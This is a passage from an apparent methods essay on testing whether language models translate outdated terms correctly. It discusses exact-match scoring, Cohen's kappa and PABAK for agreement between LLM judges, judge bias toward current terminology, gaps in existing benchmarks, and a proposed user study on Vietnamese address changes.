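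Epstein required answers to match the key exactly, which avoids relying on another model's judgement but can mark harmless differences in wording as wrong. The program once rejected "the entire limb" because the key said "entire_limb". After Epstein added a list of options to nine such questions, the number of cases that counted as wrong both with and without the rule fell from 168 to 77, perhaps partly because the questions became easier. Multiple choice also can't measure disclosure, because the model doesn't have to explain anything.

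### When two judges agree by chance

Developers often use another model to grade free-text answers, and then check how well this judge agrees with people or with a second judge. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two judges who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they choose at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the formula as

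κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of answers on which the judges agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol grade the same 1,709 answers about revised medical guidelines. On whether an answer recognised the revision, the two judges agreed 94.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.566. GPT-5 had said yes to 90.8% of the answers, and the published figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol said yes to about 95.7%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore

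(0.908 × 0.957) + (0.092 × 0.043) ≈ 0.873

and kappa is (0.945 − 0.873) / (1 − 0.873), or about 0.57.

The judges agreed less often on whether the answer fully incorporated the revision (88.5% of the time), but kappa was higher, at 0.758, because their verdicts were more evenly divided between yes and no. With that division, chance would have produced only about 52% agreement.

The low kappa for recognition is a problem for a developer who wants to find and fix failures, because the two judges would produce quite different lists. GPT-5 found about 157 answers that failed to recognise the revision, and the same figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on fewer than half of them.

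On the 300 answers that two doctors also checked, GPT-5 matched their agreed verdict on recognition 99.0% of the time (kappa 0.933). Before discussing their verdicts, the doctors had agreed with each other 96.3% of the time (kappa 0.683). GPT-5 was less reliable on full incorporation, where its kappa with the doctors was 0.705.

Some researchers avoid kappa when one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside two alternatives that are less sensitive to the imbalance, Gwet's AC1 and prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, which gives 0.89 for Zeng and colleagues' two judges on recognition. This high value hides how rarely the judges agreed on failures. A test of translation should report agreement on failures directly, especially for disclosure if nearly all the answers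 pass.

### Whether the judge prefers current terms

A judge may share the bias that the test is meant to detect. Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges favour answers labelled as recent, and *The Silent Judge* (2025) had earlier found the same preference in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Giving the judge the right answer may not solve the problem, because *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. A judge that associates the offence with seven years could therefore reject "three years" for May 2024, even when given the correct answer. None of these studies tested outdated categories, so this is only a plausible risk.

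The closest direct evidence is more encouraging. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tests models on questions about statutes, including how the law stood before an amendment. A legal expert and a model graded the same 192 answers. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.751, and the model was not much stricter or more lenient than the expert overall. But kappa was only 0.593 to 0.639 for answers that models gave from memory or after a web search, which are the kind ordinary users mostly get, compared with 0.733 to 0.805 when models used a legal collection that the researchers had prepared.

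Running the judge again won't reveal a consistent bias. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were highly consistent across repeated runs, yet strongly favoured answers in a particular position. A judge that always preferred the current term would be just as consistent. Adding a judge from another company may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the more accurate ones tended to make the same mistakes, even across providers.

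It is better to test the judge on answers that experts have already marked, with correct and incorrect examples in every cell. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 20% of correct answers that use the old category and 5% of those that use the current one, and makes no other errors. A model that is right 80% of the time on both would appear to score 64% and 76%, a 12-point gap caused entirely by the judge.

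The test should also check the judge's reasons. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if documents are current. It scores the reason for each verdict because a judge can easily flag a document for the wrong reason. To give credit for disclosure, a judge should have to quote the words that tell the user about the change. Otherwise it might give credit to any answer that contains the word "MASLD".

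### What existing tests cover

Tests published in 2026 cover several parts of this design, but none appears to combine them.

| Part of the test | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Under-translation | Phan and Nguyen | Questions written by real users |
| Over-translation | Huang and colleagues | Outdated terms supplied by the user |
| Disclosure | Phan and Nguyen, who count answers that name both provinces | Whether the answer explains the change |
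| Consequences | Zeng and colleagues | Deciding which version applies |
| Current term, old classification governs | None found | The whole cell |
| Preservation of the user's question | None found | The whole score |
| What users understand | *Pushback in a Haystack* | Outdated categories rather than false statements |

The questions in Guan and colleagues' medical benchmark also require both old and current guidance, but they name the guideline and its year, so the model never has to infer which version the user needs.

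Preservation is probably missing because it is hard to score. A judge can compare an answer with the words of a question, but only the user knows what they meant. Round-trip checks don't help, because a category can convert back correctly even when the answer is about something the user didn't ask.

### A study with users

Researchers could measure preservation and understanding with people who know Vietnam's old addresses. Half the participants would address a parcel, which requires the new ward and province. The others would locate a plot of land described in a 2019 deed, which requires the old ones. Before using the assistant, each participant would write down what they needed to find out.

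The researchers would then randomly assign each participant to one of the five responses: keep, gloss, open translation, silent translation or a clarifying question. Participants would fill in the label or mark the plot on an old map, and the researchers would check the result against what each participant had said they needed. This measures whether the answer was useful, which a satisfaction rating might miss because someone could be very pleased with a clear answer that sends the parcel to the wrong place.

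Afterwards, participants would explain in their own words whether the assistant's place names differed from theirs, and why. Some addresses should be in wards that didn't change, to catch people who report a change only because the researchers asked about one. In the group that gets a clarifying question, the researchers should also record how long the question took and whether people could answer it.

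The main result should be the share of people who both got what they asked for and correctly understood whether the terms had changed. Separate rates for the two outcomes don't give this share. If each rate is 80%, the share who did both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

The study would need about 170 people in each group, or 850 for all five responses, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% between two groups. Comparing every pair of groups would take more people.

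A medical version should use a fictional patient, because translating someone's real diagnosis without telling them could mislead them about their own health. The researchers should also explain the correct terms to everyone at the end.

An experiment with assigned tasks can't show how often people want the old category in everyday life. To find out, a developer could ask consenting users who have just typed an outdated term what they plan to do with the answer. The developer could also use their replies to weight each cell when estimating how often a model gives real users the right answer.
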